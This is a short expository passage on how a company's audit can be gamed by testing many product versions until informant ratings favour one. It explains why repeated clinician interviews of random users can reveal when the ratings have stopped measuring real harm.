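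An audit can still become a target if a company keeps testing versions until informants approve of one. Suppose it runs separate trials of ten new versions, all exactly as good as the old one, and each trial measures the difference to within about 0.04 standard deviations. The best of the ten will appear about 0.03 better than the old version by luck alone. Testing the winner again with new users would reveal that luck, but not whether the version won by making problems harder for informants to notice. Detecting that requires clinicians to interview a random sample of users each time. If informants' ratings keep improving but the clinicians find just as many people in trouble, the ratings no longer measure what the company wanted to know.
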